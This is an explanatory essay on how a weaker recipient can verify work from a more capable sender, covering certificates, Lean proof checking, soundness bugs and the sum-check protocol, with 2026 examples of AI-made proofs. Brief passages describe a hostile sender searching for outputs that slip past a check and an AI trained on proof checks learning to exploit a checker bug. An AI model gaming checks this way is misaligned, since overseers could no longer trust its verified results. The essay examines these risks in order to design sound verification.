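# Which Outputs of a More Capable Agent Can a Weaker Recipient Verify?

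## What does it mean to verify an output without trusting its sender?

Verifying an output without trusting its sender means checking it with a test whose verdict is correct even if the sender is careless or dishonest. Computer scientists have studied such tests since the 1980s, mostly for the case in which someone with a weak computer sends a job to someone with a powerful one and wants to check the result. The same problem arises whenever the maker of something is more capable than its user. AI systems now produce work that their users could not have done themselves, and novelists and scholars have asked what humanity should do with instructions from an alien civilization.

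Suppose a message contains three items: a pair of 1,000-digit numbers, a program for running an electricity grid with less waste, and a blueprint for a machine that generates power. The numbers are supposedly the factors of a far larger number that the recipients have not managed to factor, and a laptop can confirm the factors in a fraction of a second. The program is harder to verify. Engineers can read it, analyse it and run it in isolation, but each method covers only part of what the program might do. Even after studying the blueprint, the recipients may not know what the machine does until somebody builds it. For each kind of output, what can the recipients check, how much effort does checking take, and what must they still take on trust?

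### One multiplication against a search

The *sender* is the more capable agent, and the *output* is whatever it produces and hands over, such as a proof, a program, a design or a bare claim. The *recipient* is the weaker party that has to decide whether to accept or use the output. The sender may be honest, mistaken or hostile, and the recipient often cannot tell which.

The recipient hopes for an answer that is much easier to check than to find, such as the factors of a number. In *A Tale of Two Sieves*, Pomerance (1996) recalls a school contest around 1960 that gave him five minutes to factor 8,051 without a calculator. The obvious method is to try every possible divisor up to the square root, about 90. Even trying only primes, a solver fails 22 times before reaching 83. Pomerance was sure there must be a shortcut, spent his time looking for it and missed the problem. The shortcut is to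 write 8,051 as 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). Confirming the answer takes one multiplication, 83 × 97, however the solver found it. The gap between finding factors and checking them widens quickly as numbers get larger. According to the blog post *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, confirming the factors of a product of two 1,000-digit primes takes a split second, while finding them is practically impossible.

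The multiplication is an *easy check*, a test that takes far less work than producing the output and whose result does not depend on trusting the sender. Asking the sender whether it is sure would take even less work, but the recipient would have to trust the answer.

To check an output, the recipient needs a *specification*, an exact statement of the property that the output must have. Small errors in the specification matter. If the specification for factoring 8,051 is "two whole numbers whose product is 8,051", then 1 × 8,051 passes. Adding "both greater than 1" fixes this. If the recipient also needs both factors to be prime, multiplying them doesn't check that. For very large numbers, a sender can support the claim that the factors are prime with a *certificate*, extra data that makes a claim quick to check.

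Thaler's *Verifiable Computing* states two guarantees that a good check provides when a prover solves a problem and sends a verifier the answer. *Completeness* means that an honest prover can convince the verifier. *Soundness* means that the verifier catches a lying prover with high probability. Either is easy to get alone, since a check can be perfectly sound by rejecting everything or perfectly complete by accepting everything. Multiplying 83 by 97 to check a claimed factorization of 8051 gives both, with no chance of error.

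Many useful checks have a small chance of error. *Sable* (2026) describes a protocol that lets a company prove to a customer that an answer came from running a particular language model exactly, bit for bit. The chance that a false claim passes the check is at most about Q × 2^−103.4, where Q is the number of times a cheating prover evaluates a hash function (a function that turns any data into a short fingerprint) while preparing the proof. A prover who managed 2^60 evaluations, roughly a billion billion, would have at most about a one in 12 trillion chance of success.

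That number holds only under assumptions that belong to the *trusted base*, which is everything that must be correct for a passed check to mean what it seems to mean. For 83 × 97, the trusted base is little more than the recipient's own arithmetic and its reading of the specification. For *Sable*, it includes the assumptions that the hash function behaves like an ideal random one and that the model's weights, the numbers that define it, lie in a fixed range. When a company keeps its weights secret, the party vouching for that range is the one the customer distrusts. An additional proof would remove the assumption about the range, but the protocol's developers had not built one.

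In computer security, a trusted component is one that is critical to security, as Red Hat's *What is a Trusted Computing Base?* (2021) explains. The term doesn't imply that the component deserves trust, so having many trusted components is a weakness. Much verification research replaces trust in something large and opaque with trust in something small enough to inspect. *Training Witnesses* (2026), which proposes a way to check how a company trained a model, moves trust from an expensive training run to the correctness of hashing steps that take little compute.

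### Understanding, trust in the source, and a successful trial

A recipient can verify an output without knowing why the method behind it works. Pomerance likens factoring to the experimental sciences, because when a method produces a supposed factor of n, anyone can check it by division, without a theorem that the method works in general. The mathematician Maurice Kraitchik looked for pairs of squares whose difference is a multiple of the number to be factored. This method sometimes fails. For 2,041, one such pair yields the factor 13 and another yields only 1, but the failure does little harm because 1 is obviously useless. Similarly, students who learn a technique for solving differential equations without its justification can check a solution by substituting it into the equation.

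Understanding why an output works still helps the recipient in a different way, by making it easier to notice if the specification left something out.

A digital signature can establish that a program came from a particular person or company. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, calls this scheme weak because it depends on personal authority, and trusted people, or the compilers they write, can make errors or even act maliciously. He proposes instead that the program's producer deliver a proof that the program obeys a safety policy the recipient has already written and published. The recipient then has to trust its own policy and a simple proof checker. If someone tampers with the program or the proof on the way, either the check fails or the altered program also obeys the policy, so it no longer matters who sent it. A signature would establish even less if the sender were alien. It could show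 that two messages came from the same source, but nobody would know anything about that source.

An output can work whenever somebody tries it and still have a serious flaw. In 1982 Denning and Sacco proposed a three-message protocol for distributing encryption keys. Anderson and Needham recount in *Programming Satan's Computer* that nobody noticed its disastrous flaw until 1994. In the protocol, Alice signs a package containing the time and a fresh key, then encrypts it so that only Bob can open it. Because nothing inside the signed package names Bob, he can encrypt it again for a third person, Charlie, and impersonate Alice to him for as long as the time stamp remains valid. Honest runs of the protocol never reveal this flaw, so a thousand successful runs would have shown that the protocol delivers keys without showing whether a participant could abuse it.

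### Claims that something exists and claims that something never happens

The statement that 8,051 has a factor other than 1 and itself is an existence claim, and the single example 83 proves it. The statement that 8,053 has no such factor is a "never" claim, since it covers every candidate. To confirm it by trial division, the recipient has to test all 24 primes below 90, and testing only 23 would not be enough. More generally, as *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* points out, it is hard to know after a failed search whether one has looked hard enough.

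A recipient can sometimes verify a "never" claim through an argument that handles all the cases at once. A primality certificate lets the recipient confirm that a number is prime without doing the trial divisions. For some problems, a sender can supply a certificate of infeasibility, which shows that no solution exists. Formal proofs, written so that a program can check every step by fixed rules, can cover infinitely many cases in a finite text.

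Without such an argument, the recipient can only test cases, and there are soon too many to test. A program that takes a single 64-bit number as input has about 18 billion billion possible inputs. Trying them all at a billion tests per second would take about 585 years, and a program that runs an electricity grid takes far more than one number. One run is enough to check that the grid program can balance supply and demand on last Tuesday's data, but the claim that it never cuts off a hospital covers every state the grid could be in.

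The difference also favours a hostile sender. A recipient who finds one bad input can reject the program, because a single counterexample refutes a "never" claim. But the sender needs only one bad input to cause harm, and it chooses which input that is.

### Having a property and doing no harm

A passed check establishes only that an output has the property in the specification, but a recipient can easily take it to mean that using the output will do no harm.

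One of Necula's examples shows that a program can satisfy a safety policy without computing the right answer. The program is a machine-code routine that adds up the integers in a list. The policy requires it to access only permitted memory and, if it finishes, to return an integer. A routine that always returned zero would satisfy that policy, and so would one that ran forever. The policy still serves its purpose, which is to protect the surrounding system's memory, but a recipient would be misreading the proof if they took it to show that the routine adds correctly.

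People who design checks can also pick the wrong property to verify. Anderson and Needham describe a prepayment electricity meter that accepted tokens bought in a shop. Each token carried a value and a tariff code, but the designers protected only the value against forgery and forgot the tariff code. Fraudsters could produce tokens with a tariff of a fraction of a cent per kilowatt-hour, which kept a meter running almost forever.

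Even the factors in the message could do harm despite being correct. Much of the internet's security depends on large numbers being hard to factor. If the number were part of a bank's encryption key, multiplying the factors would prove them correct, but anyone who had them could read the bank's traffic.

The claim that an output "does no harm" is hard to check for two reasons. It is a "never" claim, covering every situation in which someone might use the output. It is also not yet a specification, because what counts as harm depends on what the output connects to and who uses it. A recipient can instead check a list of exact properties, but the list then becomes part of the trusted base, because the check will miss any harm the list's author didn't think of.

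### Honest senders who err and senders who search

The last digit of a payment card number is a check digit, which a simple formula computes from the others. The check catches any single mistyped digit, and a random string of digits passes only one time in ten. It is designed to catch accidents and doesn't stop a forger, who can compute the check digit too.

Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasts two computers. "Murphy's computer" suffers random faults, and a reliable program has to work despite them. "Satan's computer", a phrase from Anderson and Needham, contains an intelligent adversary who tries to make things fail in the worst way at the worst moment. One large British bank had, in effect, planned only for random faults. It stored each customer's PIN in encrypted form on the card, so that cash machines could check it while the bank's mainframes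 were busy overnight. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number, a flaw that customers who mistyped their PINs had never exposed. A criminal with a card encoder wrote a victim's account number onto his own card, typed in his own PIN and withdrew the victim's money.

A check is much less reliable when the sender can search for outputs that pass it. Suppose a check misses one bad output in a thousand. If an honest sender makes a mistake, the check has a 99.9% chance of catching it. But a hostile sender who can run the same check in private can produce bad outputs until one passes. After 10,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one has passed is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99%, and the recipient sees only that one. The bound in *Sable* includes the factor Q because a cheating prover can search in this way, so the chance of error on each attempt has to be so small that even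 an enormous number of attempts is unlikely to succeed. This can also happen without malice, because any process that generates many candidates and keeps those that pass will favour errors that the check misses.

A recipient may be able to save effort by guarding only against the most likely kind of cheating. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) distinguishes two standards for checking a company that runs a model on a customer's behalf. "Other-model soundness" covers a company that secretly substitutes a different model, while "full soundness" covers a company that may do anything. The paper's test, which follows a random path through the computation, takes little compute and suits the weaker standard, but it is very unlikely to detect subtler tampering with a large language model's output. The weaker standard is reasonable where subtler cheating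 would be infeasible or take too many resources, but a recipient has far less basis for judging this about a much more capable sender than about one of its own ability.

Some guarantees that sound absolute also depend on a limit to the sender's powers. *Training Witnesses* assumes an attacker who controls the whole training process but cannot find two inputs with the same hash. Thaler distinguishes interactive proofs, which are sound against any prover, from "arguments", which are sound only against provers with bounded computing power. Such limits are safe to assume of a human company, but the recipient has to take them on trust if the sender is an alien civilization or an AI system that knows mathematics its users do not. A recipient who checks by multiplication that 83 times 97 is 8,051 doesn't need to assume any limit on the sender.

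## Which mathematical results can be checked cheaply?

Factoring belongs to *NP*, a large class of problems that computer scientists define through certificates. A yes-or-no question is in NP if every true "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check quickly, and no certificate passes when the true answer is "no". Here "short" and "quickly" mean that the certificate's length and the checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. If the checking time grows with the square, a question twice as long takes about four times as long to check. By contrast, the time needed to search through every possibility can double each time the question gains a single symbol.

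The standard example is *satisfiability*, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each letter in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. For example, (A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C) is true when A and C are true and B is false. This assignment is the certificate, and checking it takes one pass through the formula. With three letters, a solver could try all eight assignments. With 300 letters, there are more assignments than atoms in the observable universe, but checking one still takes a single pass. Satisfiability is useful far beyond logic puzzles because, as Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) point out in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, a program can efficiently translate every decision problem in NP into it.

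For problems in NP, only "yes" answers are guaranteed to have short certificates. If no assignment satisfies a formula, the sender may have no short proof of this. Most complexity theorists expect that some unsatisfiable formulas have no short certificate of any kind, but nobody has proved it.

### A colouring that exists and one that doesn't

Heule and his co-authors proved that if someone colours every whole number from 1 upwards red or blue, some three numbers with a² + b² = c² will all have the same colour. For example, 3² + 4² = 5², so a colouring that avoids this must not make 3, 4 and 5 all red or all blue. Such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824, but not for the numbers up to 7,825. The mathematician Ronald Graham had offered $100 for settling the question.

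The colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 is an excellent certificate. It takes one bit per number, less than a kilobyte in all, and a computer can confirm in about a second that none of the 9,465 triples is all one colour.

The claim about 7,825 covers 2^7,825 colourings. The researchers split the problem into a million cases and ran a satisfiability solver on each, which took about 35,000 hours of processor time, or two days on 800 processor cores. The solver also wrote a proof that every case fails. The proof filled almost 200 terabytes, roughly 200 billion times the size of the colouring, and still took up 14 terabytes after compression.

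A single step in such a proof can be easy to follow. Suppose that 5,180 and 5,865 are red while 625 and 7,800 are blue. Because 5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825², the number 7,825 must be blue. But because 625² + 7,800² = 7,825², it must also be red. A checker can follow these two deductions and record that no valid colouring of the numbers up to 7,825 contains this combination. Apart from swapping the two colours, every valid colouring of the first 7,824 numbers contains it, so none can be extended to 7,825. The hard part is ruling out all the colourings that avoid this combination.

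Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte certificate from which anyone can regenerate the full proof in about 13,000 hours of processor time and check it in another 16,000. Together, these steps take more than 80% as much processor time as the original search. (Probabilistically checkable proofs, which a verifier tests by reading a few random places, can reduce the reading.) The certificate still greatly reduces what the recipient has to trust. The solver chose its cases using rules of thumb, which its developer tuned by hand to shorten the search from an estimated 300,000 hours, but the proof's validity does not depend on those rules. The recipient relies on a simpler checking program and on the 19 lines of code that turned the question about numbers into a formula.

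A theorem with a long proof may also have a short one. Counting shows that eleven pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only ten holes. But a proof that uses only the simplest rule for combining constraints grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. Rules that also allow new definitions give short proofs. Heule and his co-authors used a format that allows such definitions, and they leave open whether their theorem has a proof that a person could read.

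### Algorithms that return a certificate

For some problems, both "yes" and "no" have short certificates. A *certifying algorithm* returns one with every answer. Suppose someone wants to divide a group of people into two teams with no rivals on the same team. If a division exists, the algorithm returns the teams. If none exists, it returns a ring of an odd number of people, each a rival of the next. Teams would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with an odd number. The problem resembles colouring the whole numbers, except that each constraint links two people instead of three numbers, which is enough to make "no" easy to check.

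A bug in the algorithm might waste the recipient's time, but it can't make a wrong answer pass the check. The same is true of a factoring method that sometimes fails.

Certificates can also show that a solution is the best possible. *Linear programming* looks for the best plan under limits on things like labour and materials. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* uses it as an example of a problem where a powerful computer might find the solution and a phone could verify it. Suppose a workshop earns $3 per chair and $2 per stool, and can make at most four items, including at most two chairs. Two chairs and two stools earn $10. Doubling the first limit and adding the second gives 3 × chairs + 2 × stools ≤ 10, so no plan can earn more. The certificate is the pair of multipliers, 2 and 1, which proves this for every possible plan.

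A Pratt certificate lets a recipient check that a number is prime. For 8,053, the certificate consists of the number 2 and the factorization 8,052 = 2² × 3 × 11 × 61. The recipient divides 2^8,052 by 8,053 and gets a remainder of 1. The recipient then repeats the calculation with the exponent 8,052 divided by 2, by 3, by 11 and by 61, and never gets a remainder of 1. Together, these results prove that 8,053 is prime. Checking the certificate is only slightly faster than trial division for such a small number, but for a prime with 1,000 digits it is still quick, while trial division is infeasible. Finding the certificate can be very hard, because the sender has to factor the number just below the prime.

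### How Lean checks a proof

The certificates above each work for one kind of problem. A *proof assistant* is a program that checks formal proofs of theorems from almost any area of mathematics. The most prominent at present is Lean, which Microsoft developed in the early 2010s to verify software, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* recounts. Checking a theorem in Lean goes roughly as follows:

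1. An author writes the theorem as a formal statement, for example that no fraction q satisfies q × q = 2.
2. The author writes a proof, mostly as short commands. A command might run a search program or cite a theorem from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
3. Lean expands the commands into one long expression that spells out every rule and earlier theorem that the proof uses.
4. The *kernel*, a small part of Lean, goes through this expression piece by piece. In Lean, a proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Whenever the expression applies such a function to something, the kernel works out what that something proves and compares it with A. If they match, the result counts as a proof of B. If they don't, the kernel rejects the whole proof.
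5. Finally, the kernel compares what the whole expression proves with the statement from the first step.

The kernel checks only the finished expression, so mistakes that the author or the search programs make in the second and third steps don't make the check less reliable. It also doesn't matter whether a person or an AI system wrote the commands.

Lean checks proofs extremely literally. *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) includes a screenshot of an unfinished Lean proof that the square root of 2 is not a fraction. The author writes q as a numerator over a denominator in lowest terms and cites a library theorem to show that the two share no factor. The claim is true, and a human referee would hardly question it, but Lean marks the line as an error because the cited theorem doesn't prove the exact statement on that line.

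### The kernel, the axioms and the statement

After a proof assistant's kernel accepts a proof, the recipient still has to trust the kernel, the axioms, the formal statement and the computer that ran the check.

Kernels have had errors. In August 2026, Lean's developers published a report on a *soundness bug*, a flaw that can let a proof checker accept a proof of something false. An honest mathematician is unlikely to run into such a bug, but a sender that searches for one might find it. Training an AI system to produce proofs that pass could also reward it for exploiting the bug.

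Axioms are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Most theorems in Mathlib depend on no more than three standard axioms, but an author can add others, and could "prove" a theorem in one line by adding the theorem itself as an axiom. The recipient can catch this quickly with a Lean command that lists every axiom a theorem uses.

The formal statement is harder to check than the proof, because no program can determine whether it means what people think it means. Suppose somebody formalizes Graham's question as whether the natural numbers can be divided into two parts so that neither part contains numbers with a² + b² = c². Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and 0² + 0² = 0², so whichever part contains 0 breaks the condition and no such division exists. The kernel would correctly accept a proof of this in a few lines, and a reader might mistake it for a replacement for the 200-terabyte proof.

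Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians learning Lean, explains that a recipient has to test AI-written Lean code before relying on it. In many cases, including OpenAI's large release of October 2026, nobody had done this systematically by mid-November, so there is no reliable error rate for the formal statements in that release.

A formal proof can also differ from the written paper that comes with it. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found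 two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem is proved, but the Lean check doesn't show whether the paper's argument is correct.

For famous problems, the recipient can compare the statement with an existing definition. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released about 17 million lines of Lean code that prove the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. ASCII.jp's *Anthropicの数学者、AIとリーマン予想を証明か* reports that two independent tools confirmed that the code proves the standard version of the hypothesis in Mathlib. To learn what the code proves, a recipient can therefore read Mathlib's definition and the definitions it builds on, without reading the 17 million lines. A new or obscure problem may have no standard formal statement, so somebody has to write one and convince others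 that it is right.

### Who checks the checker?

Yampolskiy's *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) argues that using a program to check a proof leads to an infinite regress. A formal proof can be trusted only as much as its verifier, which needs a verifier of its own. Adding verifiers raises the probability that the result is correct but never brings it to 100%. The chain typically ends with a human, whose reasoning nobody can verify.

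Proof checkers can have bugs, but using several independent ones can make the remaining doubt very small. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities checked Alpöge's code with several independent programs written in different languages. A false proof would have had to pass all of them, and a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. The communities also ran the checks on an inert export of the proof, so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

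Those formal proofs had to be checked too, so they don't end the regress. They also can't establish that the underlying axioms are consistent without further assumptions, because Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. If the formal statement doesn't express the intended theorem, every checker will still accept a valid proof of it.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives a version of the regress for AI systems that supervise other AI systems. It argues that the top supervisor in any finite tower is uncertified, and that adding another level only moves the gap. The argument relies on the fact that no general procedure can decide whether a system that modifies itself will keep behaving as required. By contrast, checking a finished formal proof means applying fixed rules to a fixed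 text a finite number of times. The checker or the computer might still apply the rules incorrectly, but running a second checker on another computer reduces that doubt.

Benjamin Friedman, the mathematician who wrote the Proofs and Prompts post, accepts results that Lean has verified but considers this basically an appeal to authority. He thinks he doesn't know that a theorem is true until he has studied the proof and convinced himself. If knowledge requires that, then nobody knows that the Riemann Hypothesis is true from the Lean check alone. But relying on a checker is different from relying on the sender, because anyone can rerun the checker, read its code or write a competing one without trusting Anthropic or Claude.

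### AI-made proofs in 2025 and 2026

AI systems were producing serious mathematics in ordinary prose before they regularly supplied formal proofs. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Three former medallists graded the proofs. A month earlier the mathematician Terence Tao had said of such problems, "You can't hire enough humans to grade those," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. He was talking about training, in which a model may write a huge number of proofs that each need a grade.

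Research-level problems are harder to grade. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians set AI systems ten unpublished research problems in a challenge called First Proof. Publicly available systems confidently gave proofs of all ten, but only two held up under expert review, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. OpenAI entered an internal model and at first thought six of its proofs were probably correct, but mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of them. OpenAI concedes in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish for these problems without expert review.

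When a proof has to pass Lean, wrong attempts take up much less of experts' time. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports on AI agents that write Lean proofs for open problems. The best agent resolved 9 of 353 problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem. It failed on the other 344, but experts didn't have to read hundreds of plausible but faulty proofs to find that out. People still had to check that the formal statements were right.

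Some results are checked both by mathematicians and in Lean, a formal proof checker. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI reported that outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it, and plby later published a Lean proof in *Erdos90*. In August OpenAI released ten further results, each with a Lean proof. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the computing cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000. Experts soon complained to Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Lean can't detect missing citations because it checks only whether a proof is valid.

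OpenAI's largest release, on 6 October 2026, contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. An unreleased model produced them and used an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing time per result. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that, according to the repository, about 42% of the main results have a Lean formalization. Xena counts papers rather than main results and finds that around 45% come with some Lean code. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that some of the unformalized results could have problems.

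The warning proved right within a day, when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had a Lean proof. OpenAI also revised fourteen others, with changes that included repaired proofs and corrected claims. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the proofs without Lean verification, which are more than half of the total.

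These corrections don't give an error rate, because nobody has independently read the whole collection. The collection is also selective, because OpenAI has not published the problems the model failed to solve. The model had worked on roughly 4,000, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. These failures matter only for results without a faithful Lean proof. If OpenAI picked out the successes with a check that can miss errors, some of the 722 manuscripts will be failed attempts that look convincing.

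Experts need a long time just to decide which manuscripts deserve a careful reading. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty in his own field, number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had been formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The list of abstracts alone runs to about 40 pages. One of Melissa Lee's colleagues at Monash University could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems, and Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him.

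In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) reject the whole approach for this reason. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process in which people read, criticize, generalize and use its proof. This process depends on scarce human attention, which they think hundreds of unreadable manuscripts will use up. This seems right for the manuscripts without formal proofs, since three hours of computing can produce a paper that takes a specialist far longer to referee. A Lean proof removes much of that burden, because experts no longer have to read every step to find out whether the theorem is true and can concentrate on whether the formal statement is right and the result is interesting. But Lean verification doesn't address DeMillo and Lipton's other objection, that a proof nobody has understood adds little to mathematics.

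Producing the formal proof is extra work, but the sender can do it. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours to find the result and another 17 to formalize and verify it, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*. Human review has been much slower. In late October OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. It kept the proof private while a committee of five physicists, who wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it, decided what to do. Alpöge's Lean code is far longer, at 17 million lines, but the Lean and Mathlib communities had verified it within about a day.

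## How can a weak checker test a claim too large to read?

A proof checker has to process the whole proof. Checking the 200-terabyte proof about coloured numbers took 16,000 hours of processor time, and the shortest proofs of other true claims may be far longer. In an *interactive proof*, the recipient doesn't need a finished proof, but asks the sender random questions about the claim and accepts it if the answers are consistent with each other. A sender with a false claim can prepare answers that pass for only a tiny fraction of the possible questions.

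Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in the mid-1980s. MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) give the usual thresholds. An honest sender with a true claim must convince the recipient with probability at least 2/3 (completeness), and a sender with a false claim can succeed with probability at most 1/3, even with unlimited computing power (soundness). The exact numbers don't matter, because the recipient can make both kinds of error as rare as it likes by repeating the conversation many times and going with the majority result.

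The checker's questions have to be random. If the sender could predict them, it could write out the whole conversation in advance, and the transcript would be an ordinary NP certificate.

### Three questions about a sum

The *sum-check protocol* lets a recipient confirm the sum of a huge number of terms while evaluating the formula behind them only once. Thaler (2023), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, works through a small example with the formula g(a, b, c) = 2a³ + ac + bc. Each of a, b and c can be 0 or 1, so there are eight combinations, and the sender claims that the eight values of g add up to 12. Both sides calculate modulo a large prime p, keeping only the remainder after dividing by p, though the numbers here are small enough that this changes nothing.

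1. The sender leaves a open, adds up g over the four combinations of b and c, and sends the result, 8X³ + 2X + 1, where X stands for a. The recipient substitutes 0 and 1 for X and gets 1 and 11, which add up to 12 as claimed. It then picks a random challenge from 0 to p − 1, say 2. At X = 2 the polynomial equals 69.
2. The sender now has to show that the four values of g(2, b, c) add up to 69. It leaves b open and sends 34 + X. The recipient confirms that 34 + 35 = 69 and picks the challenge 3, where the polynomial equals 37.
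3. The sender has to show that the two values of g(2, 3, c) add up to 37, and sends 16 + 5X. The recipient confirms that 16 + 21 = 37 and picks the challenge 6, where the polynomial equals 46.
4. The recipient calculates g(2, 3, 6) = 16 + 12 + 18 = 46 for itself. The numbers match, so it accepts.

Now suppose the sender claims the total is 13. The correct first polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to 12, so the sender needs a different polynomial, such as 8X³ + 3X + 1, whose values there are 1 and 12. At the challenge 2 this polynomial equals 71 instead of 69, so the sender has to defend the false total 71 in the next round, and another false total in the round after that.

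| Round | Honest polynomial | False polynomial | Challenge | Honest value | False value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8X³ + 2X + 1 | 8X³ + 3X + 1 | 2 | 69 | 71 |
| 2 | 34 + X | 34 + 3X | 3 | 37 | 43 |
| 3 | 16 + 5X | 16 + 11X | 6 | 46 | 82 |

The false polynomials pass every check between rounds, since 34 + 37 = 71 and 16 + 27 = 43. In the last step, the recipient calculates 46 but the sender's polynomial gives 82, so the recipient rejects the claim. Until then, the recipient has only compared the sender's messages with each other, a point MIT's notes also stress with a two-variable example.

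A lying sender can still pass by luck. The two polynomials in the first row have the same value at X = 0, so if the recipient had picked 0, the sender could have told the truth from then on and passed. A better-chosen lie could agree with the honest polynomial at more points, but two different polynomials of degree 3 agree at three points at most. The sender therefore escapes in the first round with probability at most 3/p. In each of the other two rounds the probability is at most 1/p, because b and c appear only to the first power. This means a false total passes with probability at most 5/p. Katz, in *ZK Proofs*, gives the general bound, which is the sum of the variables' degrees divided by the number of possible challenges. Thaler multiplies the number of variables by the highest degree, which gives a looser 9/p. In practice p is often around 2^128 or larger, which makes 5/p less than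 one in 10^37. A more intelligent sender can't improve on this bound, because it depends only on the degrees and p.

Adding eight numbers directly would be quicker. With 100 variables there are more than a million trillion trillion terms, but the recipient still needs only 100 rounds and one evaluation of g. If no variable appears to a power above 3, the sender's polynomials total about 6 kilobytes.

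The sum-check protocol assumes exact arithmetic, but most engineering software rounds its numbers. In *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues adapt it to claims that a sum approximately equals a given value. The recipient chooses a tolerance for its checks, and the guarantee is weaker when the sender's claim is off by only slightly more than the tolerance.

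### What a conversation can prove

Sums like this can count the solutions of a logical formula. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "A and B" becomes A × B, "not A" becomes 1 − A, and "A or B" becomes A + B − A × B. The resulting expression equals 1 for every assignment that satisfies the formula and 0 for the rest, so its sum over all assignments is the number of solutions. (The prime p has to be larger than the number of assignments.) With sum-check, a sender can prove that this number is zero, a claim for which no short certificate is known in general.

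The theorem about red and blue numbers is a claim of this kind. If x, y and z are the colours of the three numbers in a triple, written as 0 or 1, then x + y + z − xy − yz − xz is 0 when the colours are all the same and 1 otherwise. Multiplying these expressions together for all of the roughly 9,500 triples gives 1 for a valid colouring and 0 for any other. The theorem is therefore equivalent to the claim that this product, summed over all 2^7,825 colourings, is zero. In a sum-check conversation, the sender would send about 36,000 numbers of nearly 8,000 bits each, or about 35 megabytes instead of 200 terabytes. But to produce them, it would have to compute weighted sums over an astronomical number of colourings. Nobody knows a feasible way to do that, and the two-day computer search that proved the theorem doesn't supply these sums.

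Shamir used sum-check to prove that the problems with interactive proofs are exactly those in *PSPACE*, a result written as IP = PSPACE. A computer can solve these problems with an amount of memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, however long the computation takes. It is fairly easy to show that every problem with an interactive proof is in PSPACE, since a computer with that much memory can run through all possible conversations one at a time and work out the best sender's chance of success. The surprising part is that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof. Most researchers believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP. It includes the question of whether a player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves, where an obvious certificate would need a reply to every line of play the opponent might try.

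In Shamir's protocol, proving a result can take the sender far more work than solving the problem. According to MIT's notes, proving the result of a computation that uses S bits of memory takes at least 2^(S log S) steps. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum later used sum-check to build a *doubly efficient* protocol. It works for computations with a limited number of layers, where all the steps in one layer can happen at the same time. The sender's work stays within a fixed power of the size of the computation, so an ordinary data centre could do it. The recipient does little more than read the input and spend a short time on each layer.

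### A message that cannot answer

Some senders can't take part in a conversation because they have gone silent or are too far away. The recipient then has only a text that the sender finished before seeing any challenge. The definitions of the proof systems determine what such a text can still prove.

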